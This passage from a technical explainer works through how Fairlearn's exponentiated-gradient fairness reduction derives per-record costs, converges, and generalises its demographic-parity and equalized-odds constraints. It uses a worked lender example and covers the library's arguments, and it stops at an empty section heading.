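Now consider one person in group a, which makes up a share pₐ of the n records. Selecting that person adds 1/(n pₐ) to the group's selection rate and 1/n to the overall rate. After multiplying everything by n, the costs of predicting 0 and 1 for this person are

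C0 = 1 if the true label is 1, otherwise 0

C1 = (1 if the true label is 0, otherwise 0) + λₐ/pₐ − Σλ

where Σλ is the sum of the net multipliers over all groups. The fairness terms appear only in C1, because a prediction of 0 adds nothing to any selection rate.

In symbols, the conversion of these costs into a label and a weight is

weight = |C0 − C1|, and label = 1 if C0 ≥ C1, otherwise 0

The signed_weights function in Fairlearn calculates these quantities from the current multipliers before each call to the base classifier.

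Suppose two groups are the same size, so each has a share of 0.5. The model currently selects one of them, the favored group, at a higher rate, so that group's net multiplier is positive and the other's is negative. If the net multipliers are +0.3 and −0.3, they sum to zero. Selecting someone from the favored group then adds a penalty of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and selecting someone from the other group gives a credit of 0.6. Doubling the multipliers doubles both the penalty and the credit.

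| Row | C0 and C1 at ±0.3 | Label and weight | C0 and C1 at ±0.6 | Label and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favored group, positive | 1 and 0.6 | 1, weight 0.4 | 1 and 1.2 | 0, weight 0.2 |
| Favored group, negative | 0 and 1.6 | 0, weight 1.6 | 0 and 2.2 | 0, weight 2.2 |
| Other group, positive | 1 and −0.6 | 1, weight 1.6 | 1 and −1.2 | 1, weight 2.2 |
| Other group, negative | 0 and 0.4 | 0, weight 0.4 | 0 and −0.2 | 1, weight 0.2 |

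At ±0.3, all labels keep their true values, and the two groups' weights mirror each other. At ±0.6, the favored group's positives become 0 and the other group's negatives become 1, each with a weight of only 0.2.

After that change, every label in the table records only which group the person belongs to, and the true outcomes affect only the weights. A learner with good proxies for the group then tends to select the other group and reject the favored one, which overshoots parity. In the loan data, the majority rule starts approving only applicants from the South once the surcharge passes 1.32. The new model violates the opposite constraints, so the next score update moves the multipliers back.

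With two groups, the adjustments always cancel when weighted by each group's share of the records. If the groups hold 90% and 10% of the records, each row in the small group therefore receives nine times the adjustment of a row in the large one. An adjustment of 0.13 against positive predictions in the large group goes with one of about 1.2 in favor of them in the small group, which is enough to change the small group's negative labels to positive while every label in the large group stays the same.

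Equalized odds uses the same derivation but keeps separate multipliers for people with positive and negative outcomes. For a person in group a with true label y, the fairness term in C1 becomes

λ₍ₐ,ᵧ₎ / p₍ₐ,ᵧ₎ − Σλᵧ / pᵧ

where p₍ₐ,ᵧ₎ is the share of all records with that group and label, pᵧ is the share with that label, and Σλᵧ adds up the net multipliers for that label. Small cells matter even more here. Only 20 of the lender's 200 borrowers are group A defaulters, while 50 are group B defaulters. Net multipliers of +0.1 and −0.1 on their false positive rates mean a surcharge of 1.0 for each of the 20 and a credit of 0.4 for each of the 50. The 20 rows end up with a weight of 2 each and the 50 rows with a weight of 0.6.

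### A full run on the loan data

The lender's problem is small enough to follow the whole algorithm by hand. The limit is 0.05 as before, with B = 1, η = 10 and a target gap of 0.01. The table shows selected rounds. The "score" is for the two constraints that the North-only model violates. The "surcharge" is the penalty added for approving someone in group A, and the same amount is subtracted for approving someone in group B.

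| Round | Score | Surcharge | Model from this round | Gap in the stopping test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | North only | 0.240 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.92 | Everyone | 0.061 |
| 11 | −2.5 | 0.14 | Everyone | 0.018 |
| 12 | −3.0 | 0.09 | North only | 0.015 |
| 13 | −1.0 | 0.42 | Everyone | 0.014 |
| 17 | −3.0 | 0.09 | North only | 0.013 |
| 21 | −2.5 | 0.14 | Everyone | 0.009 |

In round 1 all the multipliers are equal, so they cancel and the learner produces its ordinary, North-only model. That model exceeds two limits by 0.2, which raises their scores by 10 × 0.2 = 2. The surcharge rises to 0.92, above the 0.12 at which the majority rule switches to approving everyone. The approve-everyone model is 0.05 under every limit, so each round that produces it lowers the scores by 0.5. By round 12 the surcharge is below 0.12 and the learner produces the North-only model again, as it does every fifth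 round from then on.

The stopping test succeeds after round 21. Three of the 21 models approve only the North and 18 approve everyone, so the mixture has selection rates of 97.1% and 90.0%. Its error rate is 34.57%, compared with 34.4% for the best permitted mixture. If the run continued, the shares of the two kinds of model would approach 20% and 80%, because one round in five adds 2 to the scores and each of the other four subtracts 0.5.

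With steps this large, though, the multipliers would keep oscillating, and their average would settle near 0.118 instead of 0.06. So the stopping gap would stay at about 0.006 instead of approaching zero. The lender would have to use a smaller step to reach a target of 0.001.

### The convergence bound

Agarwal and colleagues prove that after t rounds the gap is at most

B ln(K + 1) / (ηt) + ηρ²B

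where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest amount by which any single model's value on a constraint can differ from the limit, in either direction. The first term shrinks as the rounds accumulate. The second term depends on the step size and stays put, like the leftover 0.006 in the lender's run.

The proof combines one fact about each player. Exponentiated gradient guarantees that, over t rounds, the opponent's choices do nearly as well as the best fixed λ would have done in hindsight, and the shortfall per round is at most the bound above. Call it r. The learner, for its part, makes the best possible reply in every round. For any fixed λ, it follows that

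L(Q̂, λ) = average of L(hₜ, λ)
≤ average of L(hₜ, λₜ) + r
≤ average of L(Q̂, λₜ) + r
= L(Q̂, λ̂) + r

The first inequality is the opponent's guarantee. The second holds because hₜ was the best reply to λₜ, so the mixture Q̂ can't have a lower value against λₜ. The first equality holds because L is linear in Q, and the last because L is linear in λ. The chain means the opponent can gain at most r by switching to any other λ, and a similar chain limits the learner's gain.

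A gap of at most ν has direct consequences for the training data. Let Q* be the best mixture that satisfies the constraints, and let v be the largest amount by which Q̂ exceeds any limit (zero if it exceeds none). The two halves of the stopping test together give

err(Q̂) + Bv ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν

The error rate of Q̂ is therefore at most 2ν above the best possible. Since two error rates can't differ by more than 1, the excess v is at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the error rate is within 2 percentage points of the best, and no constraint is exceeded by more than 1.02 percentage points. In the lender's run, with B = 1, the bound on the excess is 1.02, which is larger than any possible violation and so guarantees nothing, although the mixture did meet every constraint. Whether the constraints also hold for people outside the training data is a statistical question.

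To guarantee a gap of ν, the user can set η = ν/(2ρ²B), which makes the second term ν/2, and then run until the first term is also ν/2. That takes at most

4ρ²B² ln(K + 1) / ν²

rounds. For demographic parity with two groups, K is 4, and the paper uses ρ ≤ 2. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01 the formula gives

4 × 4 × 10,000 × ln 5 / 0.0001 ≈ 2.6 billion rounds

Each of those rounds trains a model. Doubling B to halve the possible violation would raise the number of rounds to about 10 billion. Adding constraints has a much smaller effect, because K appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 4 constraints to the 40 needed for equalized odds with ten groups multiplies the number of rounds by 2.3.

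### Why practice needs far fewer rounds

The bound covers the worst case for any data and any learner, but a run can end sooner. The algorithm measures the actual gap in step 4 of every round and stops as soon as the mixture is good enough. In the lender's run, where ρ is 0.3, the bound after 21 rounds is about 0.91, but the measured gap is 0.009. With the theorem's step size of 0.056 instead of 10, the guaranteed number of rounds would be about 5,800.

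Some of the excess comes from the bound ρ ≤ 2, which allows for very loose constraints. With two equal groups, neither group's rate can be more than 50 percentage points from the overall rate, so with a constraint limit of 0.01 the true ρ is at most 0.51. Using 0.51 instead of 2 reduces 2.6 billion to about 170 million, which is still impractically large, so most of the improvement must come from elsewhere.

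Much of the difference comes from the step size. For B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the theorem's step is 0.0000125. Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient starts at 2/B, or 0.02, which is 1,600 times as large, and shrinks the step only when the measured gap stops improving. After each round, it also solves a small linear program over the models found so far, which finds the right proportions faster than equal averaging. In the lender's run, both useful models had appeared by round 2, and the other 19 rounds only adjusted their shares. A linear program over those two models would have given the optimal shares of 20% and 80% immediately.

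A demonstration notebook in AIF360, whose version of the method wraps Fairlearn's, trains logistic regression on the widely used Adult income data with equalized odds across the four groups formed by race and sex. In this single run, the method called the base classifier 29 times, while the theorem would allow 4.5 billion rounds with the same B and ν as above. Accuracy on the test data fell from 84.6% to 83.4%, and the average of the true and false positive rate gaps between the sexes fell from 9.3 points to 2.4.

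### Learners that miss the best model

The theorem assumes that the base classifier always returns the model with the lowest weighted error. The lender's majority rule meets this assumption because it has only four possible models. Logistic regression and boosted trees don't meet it, because logistic regression minimizes a smooth substitute for the error rate and boosted trees build their model greedily.

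Boubekraoui and colleagues extend the proof to learners that miss the minimum of the Lagrangian by at most τ in each round. The final gap then grows by at most τ, so small errors don't accumulate over the rounds. This bound is useful only if τ is small, and users can't observe τ. The stopping test doesn't reveal it either, because it uses the same learner to find the best reply to λ̂. If the learner misses a better model, the measured gap is smaller than the true one, and the algorithm may stop too early and report success.

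The experimental evidence on this point is favorable but indirect. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested a related game in which the opponent searches a very large collection of subgroups for the one with the worst disparity in false positive rates. The learner was a heuristic that fitted one linear regression to the cost of predicting 0 and another to the cost of predicting 1, then chose the prediction with the lower estimate. Using a heuristic removed the algorithm's formal guarantee, but it still typically converged on four data sets of roughly 400 to 2,050 rows. The multipliers were capped at 10, and larger caps made no qualitative difference. The result doesn't transfer directly to Fairlearn's algorithm, because the players in this game respond to the whole history of play instead of using exponentiated gradient,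 but both methods depend on the learner in the same way.

Some newer variants don't compute the exact best reply, because training a large neural network from scratch in every round would take a lot of compute. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses a similar game but continues training the current network for a fixed number of gradient steps per round. Each round takes much less compute, but the learner only moves a step toward the best reply.

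### The source in game theory and boosting

The scheme of pairing a gradual player with one who always makes the best reply comes from Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. They studied repeated games in which one player keeps a weight on each available choice and, after every round, multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how that choice would have done. Over T rounds with n choices and losses between 0 and 1, this player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most

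√(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T

If the opponent makes the best reply in every round, the averages of both players' moves approximately solve the game. Freund and Schapire used this to give a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem, that the order of play makes no difference in a zero-sum game with randomized strategies. They also noted that the opponent's average is sparse, since each round adds at most one pure choice to it. In the reduction, the opponent is the learner, and its average is the list of trained models with their probabilities.

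The weighting rule generalizes an earlier prediction algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth. Freund and Schapire credit Hannan and Blackwell with older methods that have similar properties. Agarwal and colleagues took the game-solving scheme and used exponentiated gradient, which Kivinen and Warmuth published in 1997, to choose the opponent's moves.

Freund and Schapire applied the same scheme to boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. Boosting gives each training example a weight and raises it when the latest model gets that example wrong. In the reduction, the weights apply to the constraints and affect the training examples only through the costs C0 and C1. Boosting combines the finished models by vote, but the reduction's guarantees apply to averages across its models and would not hold for a vote. A majority vote among the lender's 21 models would approve everyone,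 which would raise the error rate back to 35%. The reduction instead draws one model at random for each prediction, so the same applicant can get different answers on different draws.

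## Whether the constraints hold on new data

The lender's mixture met its 5-point limit on the 200 borrowers in the records, but the limit is only useful if it also holds for future applicants. Agarwal and colleagues identify three errors that make a finished run fall short of the best permitted classifier for the whole population. The first is sampling error, which arises because the run uses rates from a finite sample instead of the population's rates. The other two arise because the algorithm caps the multipliers at B and stops early, at a gap of ν. More rounds can make the errors from B and ν as small as the user likes, but more computing doesn't reduce the sampling error.

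### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 2 in the 2018 paper covers any run that ends with a gap of at most ν. With high probability,

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(n^−α)

γₖ(Q̂) ≤ cₖ + (1 + 2ν)/B + Σⱼ |Mₖⱼ| Õ(nⱼ^−α)

Here err is the error rate in the population, γₖ are the constraint values in the population, and Q* is the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints in the population. There are n records, of which nⱼ satisfy event j, such as membership in group a. Õ omits constants and logarithms. For most model families α is 1/2, so halving the sampling error takes four times the data.

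In words, the mixture is nearly as accurate as the best permitted one, and it nearly satisfies each constraint. The terms with ν and B are the same as in the bound for the training data, but the sampling terms are new. The sampling term for accuracy shrinks as the whole data set grows, while the one for fairness shrinks only as the number of people in each group grows. For equalized odds, the fairness term depends on the number of people with each combination of group and outcome, so the smallest combination has the loosest bound.

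Under Theorem 3, if ν shrinks in proportion to n^−α and B grows in proportion to n^α, the errors from stopping and from the cap are no larger than the sampling error, so only the sampling terms remain. But when α is 1/2, the worst-case number of rounds grows with n².

Both theorems require looser limits in training than in the population, with cₖ + εₖ in place of cₖ. Without this slack, Q* could violate a limit in the sample by chance, and the algorithm would rule it out. The slack εₖ has to be larger for smaller groups, but Fairlearn's difference_bound is a single number for all groups. A user who sets a tighter limit than the theorem prescribes loses the guarantee that compares the trained classifier with Q*, but the proof still bounds the disparity in the population.

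The paper's appendix gives explicit constants, so the guarantee can be calculated. This example assumes demographic parity with two groups, 95% confidence and a model family so simple that its complexity adds nothing. If the smaller group has 100 of 1,000 records, the slack is 47 percentage points and the guaranteed limit is 95 points above the target, which is too loose to be useful. With 10,000 of 100,000 records, the limit is still 9.5 points above the target, while the error rate is within 2.3 points of the best. (Both figures leave out the terms with ν and B.) The theorem shows how the error depends on group size, but a lender could not use it to certify a tolerance of 0.01.

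### Small groups and small cells

A test set is more informative, because it has to measure only one finished classifier, whereas the theorem covers every model the learner might have produced. Even so, small groups remain a problem. If a classifier selects 30 of 100 people in a group, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046

and a 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Nobody can check a tolerance of 0.01 on such a group. Measuring the rate to within one point either way would take about 8,100 people.

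Equalized odds also splits each group by actual outcome. The lender has 20 defaulters in group A, so one person moves that group's false positive rate by 5 points. The 40-point gap in false positive rates has a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 64 points. Larger data sets have the same problem with rare outcomes. In 10,000 records, a group with 2% of the people and a 10% default rate has 20 defaulters.

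Small groups can reverse the apparent effect of a mitigation method. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a postprocessing method, on COMPAS and other data. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For logistic regression, the largest gap in selection rates seemed to grow from 0.545 to 0.714 under a demographic parity constraint. Among groups with at least 30 test records, the largest gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187. The same problem applies to reductions because it comes from how the gap is measured.

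Recent theoretical results also depend on group size. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that depend on the sizes of both groups for demographic parity, and on the size of the smallest combination of group and label for equalized odds. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) concludes that for a training-set gap to carry over to new data, the predictor must not adapt too closely to the training sample and the smaller group's share must not shrink toward zero.

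### Base classifiers that miss the best model

The guarantees also assume that the base learner finds the classifier with the lowest cost in each round. If the learner's cost exceeds the lowest by up to τ in each round, the bound on the excess error on the training data rises from 2ν to 2ν + τ, and the bound on the excess violation rises to (1 + 2ν + τ)/B. A large B does not necessarily make τ/B small, because it allows larger multipliers and therefore larger costs, which may increase τ.

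Users can measure any constraint violation on the training data by counting the mixture's predictions, but they can't tell how much accuracy was lost. The algorithm may also fail to find a mixture that satisfies the constraints even when one exists.

Logistic regression shows how the miss arises. The reduction gives a mistake on a given row the same cost however confident the model was. Logistic loss keeps rising as a borrower moves further to the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme cases can pull the boundary to where it misclassifies more people. An added cost that would make an exact learner switch models may therefore have a weaker or stronger effect on logistic regression. The multipliers partly compensate, because they respond to the actual yes-or-no predictions and keep rising while a constraint is violated.

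Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, have the learner minimize a hinge loss, a continuous upper bound on the count of mistakes, while the player who sets the multipliers uses the real counts.

Other methods put the smooth function into the constraint itself, as *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) does. Such a constraint can hold even when selection rates differ. Suppose two groups have two people each, with smoothed outputs of 0.6 and 0.6 in the first group and 0.9 and 0.3 in the second. Both groups average 0.6, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects both people in the first group and only one in the second.

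### Base classifiers that memorize the training data

A learner can also overfit. If it memorizes every label, each group has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% on the training data. Equalized odds then holds before the reduction changes anything, so the constraints don't affect how the model treats new people. With demographic parity, the gap between groups remains in the training data, and the reduction relabels rows to close it. But a learner that memorizes the new labels may close the gap only on the training data.

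The bound in Theorem 2 becomes useless in this case, as it should. It includes the Rademacher complexity of the model family, which measures how closely the family can match random labels. This complexity falls in proportion to 1/√n for simple families, but is at least 1/2 for a family that can match any labels. The bound doubles it, so the permitted disparity is 100 points or more.

Cotter and colleagues' COMPAS experiment comes close to the extreme case. They trained a neural network with 50 hidden units on 4,110 records, deliberately using a larger model than the data needed. The constraint limited how far the true positive rate of any of four overlapping groups could exceed the overall rate. Without the constraint, the largest violation was only 0.004 on the training data, so there was almost nothing to correct during training, but it was 0.046 on the test data.

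Laakom and colleagues measured the effect on the same data set with smaller and larger training samples. Ordinary neural networks and three methods that penalize disparity during training all had larger disparities on new data than in training, especially when the training sample was small. Some of the penalties doubled that difference. None of the three methods is a reduction, but like reductions, they measure disparity on the training rows.

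As a remedy, they drew half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 records and gender as the sensitive feature, this cut test disparity from 0.026 to 0.003 for one method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, HSIC. Less overfitting probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. Overfitting should decrease as the sample grows, but HSIC's disparity without balancing was about 0.10 at every sample size from 250 to 2,500.

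To evaluate the 2018 reduction, Agarwal and colleagues trained logistic regression and boosted trees on 75% of each data set and tested them on the rest. Grid search, which tries a fixed set of multipliers, sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results closely matched those of exponentiated gradient. This suggests that removing the last bit of disparity in training has little effect on test results.

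### Enforcing constraints on held-out data

Analysts routinely choose a model's settings on data that the model has not seen, and Cotter and colleagues choose the Lagrange multipliers the same way. The learner trains on half of the data, and the player that sets the multipliers measures violations on the other half. Woodworth and colleagues had used two data sets for equalized odds in 2017, training a complicated model on one and fitting a simple correction on the other.

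The argument for the split starts with a finite grid of possible multipliers. For each point on the grid, the training half alone determines which model the learner returns, so the held-out half only chooses among models on a list that was fixed without it. The more constraints there are, the longer the list, but the complexity of the model doesn't affect its length. The resulting bound on the sampling error of the constraints is proportional to

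√((m ln(1/ε) + ln(m/δ)) / n)

where m is the number of constraints, ε is the precision of the optimization and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A neural network and a linear model get the same bound. Small groups still get a weak one, because the constant in front grows as a group's share shrinks.

The experiments used simpler algorithms that lack this guarantee. The table shows the version closest to the 2018 reduction. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, and a violation is the largest amount by which the classifier exceeds any limit.

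| Data set | Test violation, unconstrained | Test violation, constraints on training data | Test violation, constraints on held-out half | Test error, training data vs. held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.300 | 0.001 | none | 18.1% vs. 19.5% |
| Business matching | 0.278 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 23.2% vs. 26.7% |
| Adult | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 15.6% vs. 16.5% |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 34.9% vs. 37.8% |

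When the constraints used the training data, the training violation was zero or below in every row, so the violations in the third column come entirely from the constraints failing to carry over to new data. The violation is small for the linear model on Communities and Crime and large, relative to the original violation, for the network on COMPAS. Using held-out data for the constraints nearly solved the problem on COMPAS but did not help with business matching, a Google task with separate recall limits for 16 countries. It raised the error rate in every case, by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Part of that increase comes from training the model on half as many records.

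Narla found a similar pattern with postprocessing in 2026. A random forest had a training accuracy of 99.6% on a US medical survey, and thresholds fitted to the training records raised the gap in selection rates on test data from 0.089 to 0.253. When Narla fitted the thresholds to a held-out quarter of the training data, the gap fell from 0.086 to 0.037. Logistic regression and boosted trees, which had not memorized their data, improved less with held-out thresholds than with thresholds fitted to the training records. Holding out data is therefore worthwhile mainly for learners that fit their training data almost perfectly.

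A user who doesn't want to modify the algorithm can train several classifiers with different tolerances and use held-out records to choose among them. Choosing among several classifiers adds little statistical error. With 1,000 held-out members of a group, Hoeffding's inequality implies that one classifier's measured selection rate is within 4.3 percentage points of its true rate with 95% confidence. For the same confidence to cover 20 classifiers at once, the margin is 5.8 points.

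### Mislabeled outcomes

All of these guarantees assume that the records are drawn independently from the population on which the classifier will be used, and that their outcomes and group labels are correct. If any of these assumptions fails, holding out data does not help, because the held-out records have the same faults.

Suppose 50 people in group B would repay, but the data wrongly lists 10 of them as defaulters. The model approves 30 of the 40 recorded repayers and 2 of the 10 mislabeled ones. Group B's true positive rate is then 75% on the recorded labels, and if group A's is also 75%, the constraint holds exactly on those labels. But group B's real rate is 32 out of 50, or 64%. Wrong labels affect demographic parity less because its constraint doesn't use outcomes, but the reduction still uses those labels to decide which people to select.

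Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification*, distinguish this "label bias" from "selection bias", in which the dataset omits some of a group's successful members. They argue that the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness arises partly because people measure accuracy against the biased labels. They instead propose a loss function with no fairness constraint, meant to approximate training on the true labels. This method relies on a model of how the labels became biased, which the data alone cannot confirm.

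Measuring whether a disparity remains requires an outside source of truth. Narla cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data to equalize the groups' success rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

### Wrong or missing group labels

Errors in the sensitive feature make disparities look smaller than they are. Suppose a share α of the people recorded in one group really belong to the other, and a share β of those recorded in the other group really belong to the first. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in the theorems.) If the mistakes are otherwise random, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, show that

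recorded gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

If the lender's file listed the wrong group for 15% of the people in each group, the selection rates of 80% and 30% would appear as 72.5% and 37.5%, a gap of 35 points instead of 50. To keep the true gap within 10 points, the lender would have to shrink the tolerance by the same factor and limit the recorded gap to 7 points.

The distortion is much worse when the groups differ in size. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the population and 15% of each is recorded in the wrong group, most people recorded in the small group actually belong to the large one. The recorded gap is then 0.37 times the true gap, compared with 0.7 times for equal groups, so a recorded gap of 10 points corresponds to a true gap of 27.

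Lamy and colleagues tested the correction on COMPAS with a modified version of the 2018 reduction, after flipping the recorded race of 15% of defendants. Over three random splits, the rescaled tolerance kept the true test disparity close to the requested level, with slightly lower accuracy than training on correct labels. With the uncorrected tolerance, the disparity rose well above the requested level. The correction needs estimates of the error rates, but it still worked in a second experiment, on law school data, when the estimates were somewhat off. It would not work if mislabeling depended on something else that affects the prediction, such as income. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) extends the approach to several sensitive features with more than two values.

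The reduction cannot run if group membership is missing for everyone, and Agarwal and colleagues left that case as an open problem. If it is missing for only some people, anyone who drops their records is assuming that people who withhold the information resemble those who give it.

### A population that changes after training

A model that doesn't use group membership keeps its selection rates equal only as long as the groups' other features stay the same. The lender's mixture approves everyone in the North and 80% of people in the South, so the gap in approval rates is 0.2 times the difference between the percentages of the two groups that live in the North, or 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. If the share of group B in the North drops from 30% to 20%, the gap becomes 12 points, even if everyone repays as before.

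In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census data to test whether the constraints hold in later years. They trained boosted trees on national data from 2014 to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, using exponentiated gradient to enforce demographic parity, and tested the models on data from each year to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the disparity stayed essentially constant. The same was true of a preprocessing method and a postprocessing method.

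Parity was much less predictable across states than over time. A model postprocessed to satisfy parity in one state often failed to satisfy it in another. The stability over time is encouraging for a national model used for a few years, but it is weak evidence that parity will hold for a lender that enters a new region or changes whom its advertising reaches. The finding also comes from survey data, in which nobody had a reason to change their behavior in response to the model.

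Monitoring can catch unforeseen changes. Narla tried a monitor that adds up small excesses over a gap of 0.1 and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In a simulation that moved each disparity 60% of the way back to its original level, the monitor took seven or eight steps from the start of the shift to flag five models that had met the 0.1 standard at deployment. Narla has not yet tested it on a deployed system. Its speed there would depend on how many people from the smallest group apply in each period, since a monthly selection rate based on 100 people has a standard error of 4.6 points.

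## Running the two methods in Fairlearn

Fairlearn follows the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, in which every model has a `fit` method for training and a `predict` method for applying it to data. Solving the lender's problem with logistic regression instead of the majority rule takes a few lines of code.

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
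from fairlearn.reductions import DemographicParity, ExponentiatedGradient

constraint = DemographicParity(difference_bound=0.05)
mitigator = ExponentiatedGradient(LogisticRegression(), constraint)
mitigator.fit(X_train, y_train, sensitive_features=group_train)
approved = mitigator.predict(X_test, random_state=0)
```

`X_train` holds the inputs, `y_train` the outcomes (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) and `group_train` each borrower's group. The user gives the constraint object only a criterion and a tolerance, and `fit` loads the records into it before the first round. Predictions involve a random draw, so the program sets `random_state` to make them repeatable.

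The base classifier doesn't receive the sensitive feature as an input unless X_train contains it. Fairlearn's *Passing pipelines to mitigation techniques*, a demonstration on the Adult income data, uses sex as the sensitive feature and also keeps it among the inputs, so the finished model needs it for every prediction. A user who wants a model that can make predictions without knowing group membership has to delete the column before training.

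Fairlearn's reference page lists seven arguments besides the base classifier and the constraint. The Fairlearn notes for version 0.14.0 list no changes to them.

| Argument | Default | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| objective | None, meaning the error rate | The quantity to minimize |
| eps | 0.01 | The cap on the sum of the multipliers, B = 1/eps |
| max_iter | 50 | The largest number of rounds |
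| nu | None, meaning automatic | The stopping gap below which the run may end |
| eta0 | 2.0 | The first step size, which is eta0/B |
| run_linprog_step | True | Whether to recalculate the mixture's probabilities after each round |
| sample_weight_name | "sample_weight" | The name under which the base classifier accepts weights |

The "stopping gap" is the most that either player in the game could still gain by changing only its own choice. It does not measure the gap between groups.

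### The tolerance is difference_bound, not eps

Users can easily confuse difference_bound and eps, since both default to 0.01 and both look like tolerances. The difference_bound argument is the limit c in the constraints, the furthest a group's rate may lie from the overall rate. The eps argument only caps the total of the multipliers, at 100 by default. Before version 0.5.0, eps set both limits, and Fairlearn's change log describes how the developers separated them. But the reference page still begins its entry for eps with "Allowed fairness constraint violation", which now describes difference_bound better.

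The cap does have an indirect effect on disparity. A finished run can exceed its limits on the training data by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, where ν is the stopping gap it reached. Since 1/B is eps,

distance from the overall rate ≤ difference_bound + eps × (1 + 2ν)

With `difference_bound`, `eps` and the stopping gap all at 0.01, the right-hand side is 2.02 percentage points. The reference page gives another formula, 2 × (`eps` + stopping gap), for the largest violation. If "violation" means the distance from exact parity, that formula is a valid upper bound only when `difference_bound` is no larger than `eps`, as it was when a single number set both.

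Suppose the lender wants the 5-point limit but writes eps=0.05 and leaves DemographicParity() at its default. The run uses a 1-point limit. On the loan data, the best permitted mixture approves everyone 96% of the time, with an error rate of 34.88% instead of 34.4% and a gap between the groups of 2 points instead of 10. This limit is stricter than the lender wanted, but the guarantee on the training data is still only about 6 points.

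Lowering eps below 0.01 tightens the guarantee but raises B, and the worst-case number of rounds grows with B². Checking the finished mixture's measured rates is usually more useful.

### Changing the objective

Since version 0.8.0, ExponentiatedGradient has accepted an objective other than the plain error rate. According to Fairlearn's reference pages, ErrorRate takes separate costs for false positives and false negatives. The method then multiplies each cost by the share of all records with that type of error and minimizes the sum.

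The choice of costs can change the result drastically. Suppose a lender sets the cost of a default to 2 and the cost of turning away a good borrower to 1. Without a constraint, the North-only model still has the lowest cost, at 0.43 per borrower, while approving everyone now costs 0.70 and approving nobody costs 0.65. If the gap in selection rates may be at most 10 points, the best mixture therefore approves nobody 80% of the time and uses the North-only model the rest of the time. The groups' approval rates are then 16% and 6%, compared with 96% and 86% under the default objective, although both mixtures satisfy the constraint with the same 10-point gap.

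### Recalculating the probabilities

From the second round on, Fairlearn takes all the models it has found so far and calculates the best probabilities for them. Write errⱼ for the error rate of model j and γₖⱼ for its value on constraint k. The linear program looks for probabilities qⱼ and one extra number s that minimize

Σⱼ qⱼ errⱼ + B s

subject to

Σⱼ qⱼ γₖⱼ − cₖ ≤ s for every k

where s is at least zero and the probabilities add up to 1. At the solution, s is the largest amount by which the mixture exceeds any limit, and B is the price per unit of excess. This is the same game as before, restricted to the models already found, and B times s is what the opponent's best reply costs the learner.

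Suppose Fairlearn ran the lender's majority rule with a difference_bound of 0.05 and its other defaults. In round 1 each of the four multipliers is 20, so they cancel and the learner produces the North-only model. That raises the penalty for approving group A to 0.4 in round 2, and the learner approves everyone. The linear program can now mix these two models. If q is the probability of using the North-only model, the error rate is 0.35 − 0.03q and the excess is 0.25q − 0.05 wherever that is positive. With the excess weighted by 100, the best q is exactly 0.2. The hand-worked run with equal averaging was still at 3 models out of 21 when it stopped.

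The linear program takes little time to solve because it has one unknown per model and involves no training. Checking the new mixture's stopping gap does require training, since the learner has to look for its best reply. In a copy of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* from shortly before version 0.5.0, each round compares the equal average with the recalculated mixture and keeps whichever has the smaller stopping gap. Setting `run_linprog_step` to `False` leaves only the equal average.

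### Other departures from the published algorithm

In the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, the user chooses ν, but Fairlearn sets nu from the data by default. It calculates the standard error of the round 1 model's error rate and multiplies it by a constant, since there is little point in optimizing the error rate more finely than it can be estimated from the data. The standard error is about 0.033 for the lender's 200 records and about 0.002 for 34,000 records with an error rate of 15%, so a larger data set leads to a stricter stopping test.

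This rule fails when the base classifier memorizes its training data. If the first model makes no mistakes, nu is zero. The code stops early only when the stopping gap is below nu, so it runs all 50 rounds however good the mixture is. Random forests are likely to cause the same problem because they can come close to perfect training accuracy. Setting nu by hand avoids the problem.

The automatic nu shrinks with the square root of the number of records, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for most model families. In their theory, B grows at the same rate, but Fairlearn keeps B at 100 unless the user changes eps.

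The published algorithm continues until the stopping gap is small enough. Fairlearn stops after max_iter rounds even if the gap is still too large, and returns the mixture from the round with the smallest gap, which may not be the last round. It also runs for a minimum number of rounds, so the lender's run would continue for a while after finding the best mixture in round 2.

Fairlearn can also shrink the step size, which the theorem keeps fixed. It decides whether to do so only at checkpoints, which become less frequent as the run goes on.

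### What to inspect after training

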